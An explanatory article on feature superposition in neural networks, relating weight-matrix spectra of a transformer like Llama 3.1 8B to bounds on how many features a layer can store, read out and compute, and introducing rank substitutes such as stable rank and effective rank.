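# What weight spectra reveal about representational dimension and feature superposition

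## What are features, superposition and a weight spectrum?

Feature superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than its layers have dimensions. A layer outputs a list of numbers, called the activation vector, whose length m is the layer's width. If every property had its own direction in this m-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others, the layer could represent at most m properties. In superposition the directions overlap, so the layer can represent more than m properties, but with some interference between them.

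These directions depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are arranged in matrices, and every matrix has a spectrum, a list of numbers that measure how strongly it stretches inputs pointing in different directions. Anyone with the weights can compute a spectrum without running the network. Finding the properties that a network represents is far harder, so researchers would like to know how much they can learn about those properties from a spectrum.

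### The matrices of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds an update to it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is small enough to use as an example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

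A layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between a token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much of the earlier token's value the later token receives. An output matrix then converts the mixture of values into a vector that the layer adds to the token's activation vector. Llama does this in 32 parallel "heads" of 128 dimensions each. Every four query heads share one set of keys and values, so there are only 8 sets, and the key and value matrices are each a quarter of the size of the query matrix.

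The second step, the feed-forward step, treats each token separately. For an activation vector x it computes

W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ].

The gate and up matrices each produce 14,336 numbers. SiLU is a smooth function that brings large negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each of the 14,336 products is the activation of one neuron. The down matrix then maps these activations back to width 4,096, so each neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its column of W_down. The unembedding matrix has one row per token. After the last layer, each token's score is the inner product of its row with the activation vector, and the token with the highest score is the model's most likely next token.

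| Matrix in Llama 3.1 8B | Rows × columns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | what each token looks for |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | what each token can match |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | what each token passes on |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | attention's addition to the activation vector |
| Gate, up (one each) | 14,336 × 4,096 | the two factors of each neuron's activation |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | the neurons' addition to the activation vector |
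| Unembedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | one score per token |

Some papers write these matrices with rows and columns exchanged, which doesn't change the spectrum. Each layer has seven of these matrices, and the unembedding matrix is separate from the layers. *OneComp* (2026), a paper on model compression, notes that these layer matrices contain most of a model's parameters. In this model, they contain about 7.0 of the 8.0 billion.

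### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The usual assumption about how networks do this, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N,

where f_i is the value of feature i (zero when the feature is absent) and w_i is its feature direction. The idea grew out of word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The hypothesis concerns only this last stage. Whether a text is French may be a very complicated function of its letters; what has to be linear is the map from the feature values to the activations.

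How well the hypothesis holds depends heavily on what we count as a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, which are readouts fitted to labelled examples, could tell white stones from black ones in its activations with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to separate the current player's stones from the opponent's. The survey also lists features that do not lie along single directions, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, and numbers, which lie along a spiral. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is therefore false. The weak version, that some are, has plenty of support and is hard to refute.

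There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. Any count of the features in a real model is therefore vague too.

### Overlap, interference and rotation

Suppose a later layer reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with w_i. It gets

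⟨w_i, h⟩ = ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with w_i. When N is larger than m, some overlap is unavoidable because an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover every feature in the set to within a chosen error. The second condition is needed because directions could overlap so much that the features' values couldn't be recovered. The decoder may be any function of h. The simplest kind is a linear readout, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, but some features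 can be recovered only by a nonlinear decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which derives bounds on feature counts, also treats being represented linearly and being linearly readable as separate assumptions.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, though people often confuse the two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. It starts with two neurons that each respond to one feature, then rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Rotating them back restores the original arrangement exactly.

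There is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons inside the feed-forward step, because SiLU acts on each coordinate separately. There is much less reason to expect this for the axes of the activation vector passed between layers, since one could transform that space, undo the transformation in the next weights, and have the same model, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out for word embeddings.

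The case for superposition in real networks at first relied heavily on polysemantic neurons, and recent work has weakened that support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, which came from the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the activation vector rather than what activates them. One neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated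 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Even if every neuron has a single clear job, the 14,336 columns of a down matrix have to fit into 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Such neurons would be evidence against one argument for superposition, but they wouldn't reduce the number of directions that share the activation vector.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a setting in which they could watch superposition happen, so they invented the features themselves. Each input is a list f of N numbers. Each number is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and N columns squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and the network tries to rebuild the original as

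ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of N constants that training adjusts along with W. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the experimenters assign to each feature. Column i of W is by construction the direction of feature i.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the inputs were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, the network began to represent extra ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The less important features paired up first, and at high sparsity all of the features were in superposition. In a smaller model with five features and two dimensions, the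 features formed a regular pentagon when the inputs were 90% sparse. The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt, like a phase change.

Two opposing terms in the loss account for most of this. In the linear model the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²,

with I_i the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, the second grows as their directions overlap, and without a nonlinearity it never pays to go beyond m features. The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature i is the only active one, at full strength, its interference with feature j costs ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩ + b_j)², and that is zero if the inner product is negative and b_j is zero. Negative interference is free, hence the opposite pairs. A negative b_j can wipe out small positive overlaps too. All this works best when two features seldom occur together,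 which is why sparsity matters so much.

The experiment proves that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but it gives little evidence of how common superposition is. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work showed that the experiment's assumption that features occur independently of each other matters a great deal. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar model on data recording which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that often appear together can help to reconstruct one another. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and the directions for the twelve months form a circle. Because this kind of interference is useful, training need not push such directions as far apart as possible.

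### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A single dimension represents the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so W = [1, −1] and h = f₁ − f₂.

With b = 0, the toy model estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are right when only the first feature is present (h = 1), when only the second is present (h = −1), and when neither is present (h = 0). They are wrong only when both features are present, because the features cancel, leaving h and both estimates at 0. This happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the unexplained share of the variance is p²/[p(1 − p)] = p/(1 − p). This share is about 11% for p = 0.1 and about 1% for p = 0.01, and it approaches zero as the features become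 rarer.

A linear readout can't do this. The best linear readout for the first feature is p + h/2. When features are rare, it gives roughly ½ instead of 1 when only the first feature is present, and roughly −½ instead of 0 when only the second is present. Half of the variation in h comes from the second feature, and rescaling h can't remove it. The readout therefore explains exactly half of the first feature's variance for every p.

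Sharing a dimension is still worthwhile for a network that has a ReLU. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting 0 for the second gives a total expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² when the two features share the dimension. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. When a linear probe explains only half of a feature's variance, a nonlinear readout may therefore still recover that feature almost perfectly.

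### Singular values

A matrix sends the unit circle to an ellipse (in more dimensions, the unit sphere to an ellipsoid). The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. Each singular value has two singular vectors, an input direction and the output direction the matrix sends it to.

For example, two feature directions of length one, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), could form the columns of a 2×2 matrix W. Their inner product is 0.6. The Gram matrix WᵀW, which contains all inner products between feature directions, has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular values of W are their square roots, σ₁ ≈ 1.26 and σ₂ ≈ 0.63. The larger singular value corresponds to the input (1, 1), where both features increase together and their effects partly add up because the directions overlap. The smaller corresponds to (1, −1), where one feature increases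 while the other decreases and their effects partly cancel. If the two directions were perpendicular, both singular values would be 1. If they were identical, the singular values would be about 1.41 and 0, and W would have rank one.

The output singular vectors here are roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Neither can be w₁ or w₂, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and these two features are not.

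Any matrix W has a decomposition of this kind, W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the output vectors, the columns of V are the input vectors, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values. The number of singular values is at most the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 1,024 for the key and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B and 4,096 for all the others, including the unembedding matrix with its 128,256 rows. The spectrum is the full list of singular values from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of nonzero values, and effective-rank measures are continuous substitutes for it. Rotating the activation space leaves every singular value unchanged, so the 45-degree turn that made two clean neurons polysemantic would not change the spectrum.

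### Where the features are in a trained network

In the toy model, each column of W represents one feature, and the columns' lengths and angles show which features share a dimension. No weight matrix in a trained transformer is guaranteed to have columns or rows that correspond to features. The columns of a down matrix belong to neurons, and researchers disagree about whether a neuron amounts to a feature. The columns of the query, key, value, gate and up matrices belong to the 4,096 coordinates of the activation vector, which need not mean anything individually. The unembedding matrix comes closest to the toy model because each of its rows belongs to a known token, but a token is an output rather than a property such as "this text is French". Researchers must estimate the matrix of feature directions in the linear representation hypothesis, and they don't know in advance how many columns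 it has.

Researchers usually estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They hope that these directions are the features. SAE results need to be interpreted carefully, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

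## How many features can a layer of a given width hold?

Nobody knows how many features a trained layer represents. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which the researchers who made the count thought was probably orders of magnitude too low. Mathematics can set limits, but they depend on what it means for a layer to hold a feature. It could mean only that the feature has a direction, or also that a later layer can read the feature's value while other features are active, or compute something new from it.

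Suppose a layer as wide as those of Llama 3.1 8B (m = 4,096) represents N = 1,000,000 features, each with a direction of length one.

### Perpendicular and nearly perpendicular directions

With perpendicular directions, the example layer could hold at most 4,096 features, one per dimension.

Allowing small overlaps raises the number enormously. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses a standard construction, which sets every coordinate of every direction to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin toss. The inner product of two such directions is an average of m random signs, so it is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, its size exceeds a chosen limit μ with probability at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair at all exceeds μ is less than N²·exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every overlap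 within μ. That works for

N ≤ exp(mμ²/4),

which is exponential in the width. For m = 4,096 it gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to the same conclusion. It states that one can project any N points into a space whose dimension is of order log N while nearly preserving all the distances between them. Such a projection also keeps N perpendicular directions nearly perpendicular. A lower bound by Noga Alon shows that no other arrangement can use far fewer dimensions.

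This result, which people often cite as the reason a layer can hold exponentially many features, only concerns pairs of directions, but a layer has to represent sums of them. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These directions are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero. An input with all three features equally active therefore produces the same activation vector as an input with none, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

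### Overlap that no arrangement avoids

When N exceeds m, there is a minimum total amount of overlap, and the proof takes only a few lines. The Gram matrix WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m, which are the squared singular values of W. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace is N and the eigenvalues sum to N. The squares of all its entries have the same sum as the squares of its eigenvalues, which gives

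Σ_a λ_a² = N + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m numbers that sum to N have squares that sum to at least N²/m. Subtracting N from both sides leaves

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² ≥ N(N − m)/m.

Equality holds exactly when all m eigenvalues are equal. The frame operator WWᵀ is then a multiple of the identity, so the columns of W form a tight frame and the spectrum of W is flat.

The sum runs over N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. Dividing and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

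max_{i≠j} |⟨w_i, w_j⟩| ≥ √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))).

For the example layer, the Welch bound is √(995,904/(4,096 × 999,999)) ≈ 0.0156. Adding more features hardly changes it, because it never rises above 1/√m, which is 0.015625 here. The Welch bound alone therefore doesn't limit the number of features.

These small overlaps add up. In the example, one feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least (N − m)/m ≈ 243 on average, while its squared overlap with itself is 1. If all million features were active, with independent values of equal variance, reading a feature along its own direction would pick up about 243 times as much interference as signal, measured by variance.

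*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that this floor still applies when the linear readouts are chosen separately from the feature vectors, provided each readout gives its own feature a weight of exactly 1. The proof works because the matrix of all readouts against all features still has rank at most m and trace N.

Borobia and colleagues show that closeness to this lower bound is not a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. Under the best linear readout, random directions had 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the minimum cross-talk. For 40 released matrices (24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 down matrices from a language model), the range was 1.0055 to 1.2018, so every learned set of directions had more cross-talk than a random set of the same shape. They also note that several copies of the same m perpendicular directions reach the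 minimum exactly, even though no decoder can distinguish two features that share a direction. This is possible because the bound limits only the total overlap, not how it is distributed among the features.

### Reading features when few are active

Suppose only k features are active at once, with values of ±1, and the feature directions are random. The interference in each readout is then a sum of k small terms with random signs, with a typical size of √(k/m). With 25 active features in the example layer, that is 5/64, or about 0.08, which is small compared with a signal of 1.

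How large k can be depends on the decoder. The most powerful practical decoders come from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. One such decoder, basis pursuit, considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A classical theorem by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho shows that a width of order

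k log(N/k)

is enough for this to recover every list with at most k nonzero values exactly. Random directions satisfy the theorem's conditions with high probability. The main condition, the restricted isometry property, is that W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list.

Basis pursuit has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a transformer's next step starts with a matrix multiplication, which is a set of linear readouts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the width needed for each of N features to have one fixed linear readout that comes within ε of its true value, for every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. For fixed ε, a width of order k² log N is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k)·log(N/k) is necessary. When k is fixed, both kinds of decoder can handle exponentially many features in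 the width. But doubling k roughly doubles the width that basis pursuit needs, and nearly quadruples the width that linear readouts need.

The proof that a width of order k² log N is enough uses the coin-toss directions again and reads each feature out along its own direction. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, k active features can cause an error of at most ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the earlier formula gives a width of 4k² ln N/ε². With m = 4,096, a million features and an error of at most ½, this guarantees correct readouts for at most four active features.

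The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every choice of directions and readouts. Let r_i be the probe vector that reads feature i, and let R be the matrix whose columns are these vectors. The argument has four steps.

1. Each probe must respond to its own feature with a weight close to 1, so the N × N table RᵀW has diagonal entries close to 1. Its rank is at most m.
2. Say that feature j interferes with probe i if |⟨r_i, w_j⟩| exceeds ε/k. No probe can have 2k interfering features. At least k of them would push the readout the same way, and an input with just those k features active would cause an error above ε.
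3. Alon's theorem states that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. For a group of n features without interference, the rank must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log n. If m is smaller than this, every group of n features contains at least one interfering pair. The proof applies this to every group of size n = N/(4k + 1).
4. Now draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines a graph must have if every group of n points contains one, gives at least N²/(2n) − N/2 lines. Some probe then has at least 2k interfering features, which contradicts step 2.

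Applying Alon's theorem once to the whole table would give only one interfering pair. The k² comes from finding a pair in every group and then using Turán's theorem to show that many of these pairs involve the same probe.

### Why a feature can have two vectors

The proof depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another feature's direction, and places no direct restriction on the overlap between the directions w_i and w_j. The directions from the earlier 2 × 2 example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), have an inner product of 0.6, but the probes r₁ = (1, −0.75) and r₂ = (0, 1.25) read both features perfectly, with each probe perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

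With more features than dimensions, the readout can't be perfect, but a feature's probe can still differ greatly from its direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* starts from nearly perpendicular vectors c_i, then adds a large multiple of one fixed vector to every feature direction and a large multiple of a different fixed vector to every probe. This makes the feature directions nearly parallel to one another, and likewise the probes, yet each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction. Linear readout still works at a width of order k² log N. The construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, a feature's probe and direction must be nearly the same.

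A high cosine similarity between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that a network confuses the two features. The shared vector would also produce one very large singular value that dominates the spectrum of W but is unrelated to the number of features.

### Every input or typical inputs

The k² bound applies when a readout must work for every possible combination of k active features. For features that are either present or absent, it also applies to a linear readout followed by a threshold, so adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help. The ReLU that recovered two rare features from one dimension doesn't contradict the bound, because it failed whenever both features were present.

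Allowing rare failures lowers the required width a great deal. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features in advance and then draws the directions at random. Without noise, the probability that any of the N readouts is off by ε or more is at most

2N·exp(−mε²/(2k)),

so a width of order k log N suffices. With m = 4,096, a million features, an error below ½ and a failure probability of 1%, this permits 26 active features, compared with four for the guarantee that covers every input. Both numbers come from sufficient conditions, so the true limits may be higher.

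For ordinary text, the typical case is probably more relevant, as long as features with overlapping directions don't tend to be active together. Searching for inputs that make a model fail is closer to the worst case. Real networks also may not be limited to linear readouts. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding over several layers, but the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

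The same trade-off seems to hold after training. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that, in trained toy models, the width needed to represent every feature grows with the average number of active features, following the compressed-sensing formula.

All the exponential counts assume that k stays fixed as N grows. If a fixed share p of the features is active instead, then k = pN, and setting the width equal to k ln(N/k) gives

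N/m = 1/(p ln(1/p)).

The number of features now grows only in proportion to the width. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) applies this formula to Pythia-410M, a small open language model, with about 0.8% of features active, and gets roughly 27 features per dimension. This estimate is rough because the formula sets an unknown constant to 1. The formula also gives infinity when every feature is always active, though the right answer is one feature per dimension. Still, it shows how much the number of features a layer can hold depends on whether a wider model, with more features, also has more of them active at once.

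### Average error of a linear readout

Researchers often judge a linear probe by the share of a feature's variance that it explains. Here the limit is much stricter, and sparsity doesn't relax it. Suppose the N features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The readouts estimate f as RᵀWf, and the expected squared error, summed over features, equals the sum of the squared entries of RᵀW − I. The identity matrix has N singular values equal to 1, while RᵀW has rank at most m. The best matrix of rank m reproduces m of those singular values and misses the rest, so, as Shi and colleagues set out, the total error is at least

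N − m.

For N = 2 and m = 1, this matches the earlier example, where the best linear readout explained half of each feature's variance. In the example layer, linear readouts can explain at most m/N of the total variance, or about 0.4%.

This is consistent with the earlier results, in which linear readouts worked well, because a readout can detect a feature reliably while explaining almost none of its variance. Suppose 25 of the million features are present at a time, each with value 1. Each feature is almost always absent, so its variance is only about 0.000025. The interference in its readout has a variance of about 25/4,096 ≈ 0.006, some 244 times larger. But the standard deviation of the interference is only 0.08, so a threshold at ½ is more than six standard deviations from both 0 and 1 and detects the feature almost without error. Explained variance matters more when a network needs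 the exact values of many features at once, because their small errors then add up.

### Numerical precision

None of these bounds depends on precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any amount of information in its digits, but real activations have limited range and resolution. If each coordinate lies between −A and A, and a later layer can only distinguish values at least δ apart, there are at most (1 + 2A/δ)^m distinguishable activation vectors, so the layer can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2A/δ) bits.

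With 16-bit numbers, the example layer carries at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Specifying which 25 of a million features are active takes about 415 bits, so storage precision is far from being the limiting factor. Noise could make the usable precision much lower. Even then, the bound limits how many combinations of active features the layer can distinguish, and the number of features could be very large if few of them are active together.

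### Computing new features

To be useful, a layer must also compute new features from the ones it stores, and the exponential counts for storage don't apply to computation. Theorists usually study the AND of two features, which is present exactly when both inputs are, as in "this text is French and about law".

Adler and Shavit ask how many parameters a network needs if, with suitable weights, it can compute any ordered list of N′ such ANDs. Different lists are different functions, so each needs its own setting of the parameters. Rearranging a single list already gives N′! possibilities, and specifying one of them takes about N′ log₂ N′ bits. If a network consists of a fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, it has only of order m² bits. So the number of new features is at most of order

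m²/log m.

The limit still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. It also doesn't depend on the activation function or the wiring, because the proof uses only the number of possible parameter settings. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million parameters, so at 16 bits each, the same argument limits it to about 136 million arbitrary ANDs.

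Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √N′ log N′ neurons. In the simplest version, each AND gets its own random set of neurons. Each input that is present adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Because the sets overlap, neurons also pick up stray signals from other ANDs. The next matrix averages over each set to dilute these signals, and a threshold removes what is left. Inputs that feed many ANDs need a different scheme. The outputs are exact and can serve as inputs to another such network.

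The basic construction requires extreme sparsity, with only two inputs active at a time. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required size by a factor of order k·2^k·log N, and for k = 25, k·2^k alone is more than 800 million.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the ANDs of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of N features, with the inputs themselves in superposition. The layer's width m is of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it computes of order m⁴ new features, which at first seems to exceed the m² limit. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages over the neurons connected to both inputs.

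The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. "All pairs" is one fixed function, so the layer's weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. A later layer that used only particular ANDs would have to select them with its own weights, which the width of √N doesn't include. Adler and Shavit's limit is therefore more informative for a network that must learn an arbitrary collection of facts and rules, but it doesn't restrict what a layer can do on a single regular task.

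For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that push noisy values back towards 0 and 1. Their networks of width m can reproduce logical circuits of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of sufficiently sparse inputs. The required width also grows with k².

If a network only has to read ANDs from a stored activation vector, with a separate threshold unit for each one, the width can be much smaller. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) finds the exact leading constants for random directions and random sparse inputs. When log k is negligible compared with log N and the threshold is set midway, at 3/2, all the answers are correct with high probability once the width exceeds 8k ln N. For the expected number of errors to approach zero, the width must exceed 16k ln N, because a rare input can produce many errors at once. Better thresholds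 and weights reduce these widths to 2k ln N and 4k ln N, respectively. These widths exclude the roughly N²/2 units that read the stored vector.

There is little evidence that training finds such solutions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* refers to later experiments in which small networks, trained in the ordinary way on ANDs, developed the same dedicated sets of neurons. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model trained on the all-pairs task didn't come near the theoretical limits, though the experiment restricted only the number of neurons and left plenty of parameters.

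Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. So a successful probe for "French and about law" doesn't show that training produced that feature, or that the model uses it.

### Ceilings set by the architecture

The width of 4,096 applies to the activation vector that passes between layers, but some parts of a transformer are much narrower. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values in each attention head have only 128 dimensions. The head's combined value and output matrix therefore has rank at most 128, so its output depends on at most 128 dimensions of a token's vector, however many features the vector contains. The same limit applies to the match between queries and keys. Because heads share values, all the heads in a layer together receive at most 1,024 dimensions from any one token.

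A head can pass on more than 128 features by keeping them in superposition, but the smaller space makes them overlap more. For a million features, the Welch bound rises from 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions to 0.088 in 128. A head that serves a narrow purpose may drop most features, which does no harm if the next step doesn't need them.

The feed-forward step has the opposite imbalance, with 3.5 neurons for every dimension they write to. If the columns of the down matrix are scaled to length one, each neuron's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 2.5 on average. The down matrix also maps at least 10,240 independent combinations of neuron activations to zero. Both bounds follow from the matrix's shape alone and hold before any training, so they don't show how many features the model has learned.

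| What is limited | Bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | at most m | no overlap |
| Nearly perpendicular directions | exp(mμ²/4) are possible | every overlap at most μ; says nothing about sums |
| Total squared overlap | at least N(N − m)/m | directions of length one; N > m |
| Largest overlap | at least √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))) | same |
| Width for sparse optimisation | order k log(N/k) is enough | at most k active features; suitable directions, such as random ones |
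| Width for linear readout, every input | order k² log N is enough; order (k²/log k)·log(N/k) is necessary | fixed error; one fixed readout per feature |
| Width for linear readout, typical inputs | order k log N is enough | random directions; active set fixed in advance; rare failures allowed |
| Total squared error of linear readouts | at least N − m | uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 |
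| Information in the activation vector | at most m log₂(1 + 2A/δ) bits | coordinates between −A and A; resolution δ |
| Arbitrary lists of ANDs | at most order m²/log m new features | fixed number of layers and of bits per parameter; must handle any list |
| ANDs of all pairs of N features | width of order √N is enough, up to logarithms | fixed k and error; one fixed task; later readout weights not counted |
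| One attention head | passes on at most 128 dimensions | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Down matrix | 14,336 neurons share 4,096 dimensions | Llama 3.1 8B |

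## How is the number of dimensions in use read from a spectrum?

A layer has m dimensions, but its weight matrices may stretch inputs strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. Researchers would like a single number for how many dimensions a matrix effectively uses. Rank, the obvious candidate, is almost useless for trained weights.

### Why rank is uninformative

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A square matrix has a zero singular value only if its rows are linearly dependent, and *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) notes that such matrices form a set of measure zero. A matrix of independent, continuously distributed random entries therefore has full rank with probability one. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in ordinary training drives a singular value to exactly zero.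 *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer transformer through 30,000 training steps, and the smallest singular value didn't collapse to zero in any layer. *SMoA* (2026) describes pretrained transformer matrices in general as long-tailed and numerically close to full rank.

The rank is also sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. Adding random noise of one part in a million to every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one raises its rank to 1,000, although the matrix still maps inputs to almost the same outputs. Software avoids this by treating singular values below some tolerance as zero, but the computed rank then depends on the tolerance.

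Rank is still useful where the architecture limits it, as in the combined value and output matrix of a 128-dimensional attention head. Elsewhere, it usually equals the matrix's number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

### Four substitutes

Three of the usual substitutes use squared singular values, whose sum people often call the matrix's energy. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, σ_i² is proportional to the output's variance along the i-th output singular vector.

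The **stable rank** is the energy divided by the largest squared singular value:

Σσ_i² / σ₁².

The stable rank depends only on the total energy and the energy of the strongest direction, so spectra that distribute the remaining energy differently can have the same stable rank. A stable rank of 50 means only that the strongest direction has one fiftieth of the energy. Small perturbations barely change the stable rank, which is why Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the rank in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*.

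The **participation ratio** uses every singular value but gives the large ones most of the weight:

(Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴.

The participation ratio equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. If one of those n values shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains.

The **effective rank** comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*. They worked on signal-processing problems in which one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank, and standard numerical optimisation can't minimise a quantity that changes in whole-number jumps. Their continuous replacement divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, p_i = σ_i/Σσ_j, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

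exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rescaling the matrix doesn't change the effective rank. Because the effective rank uses unsquared singular values, a long tail of small ones can contribute a lot.

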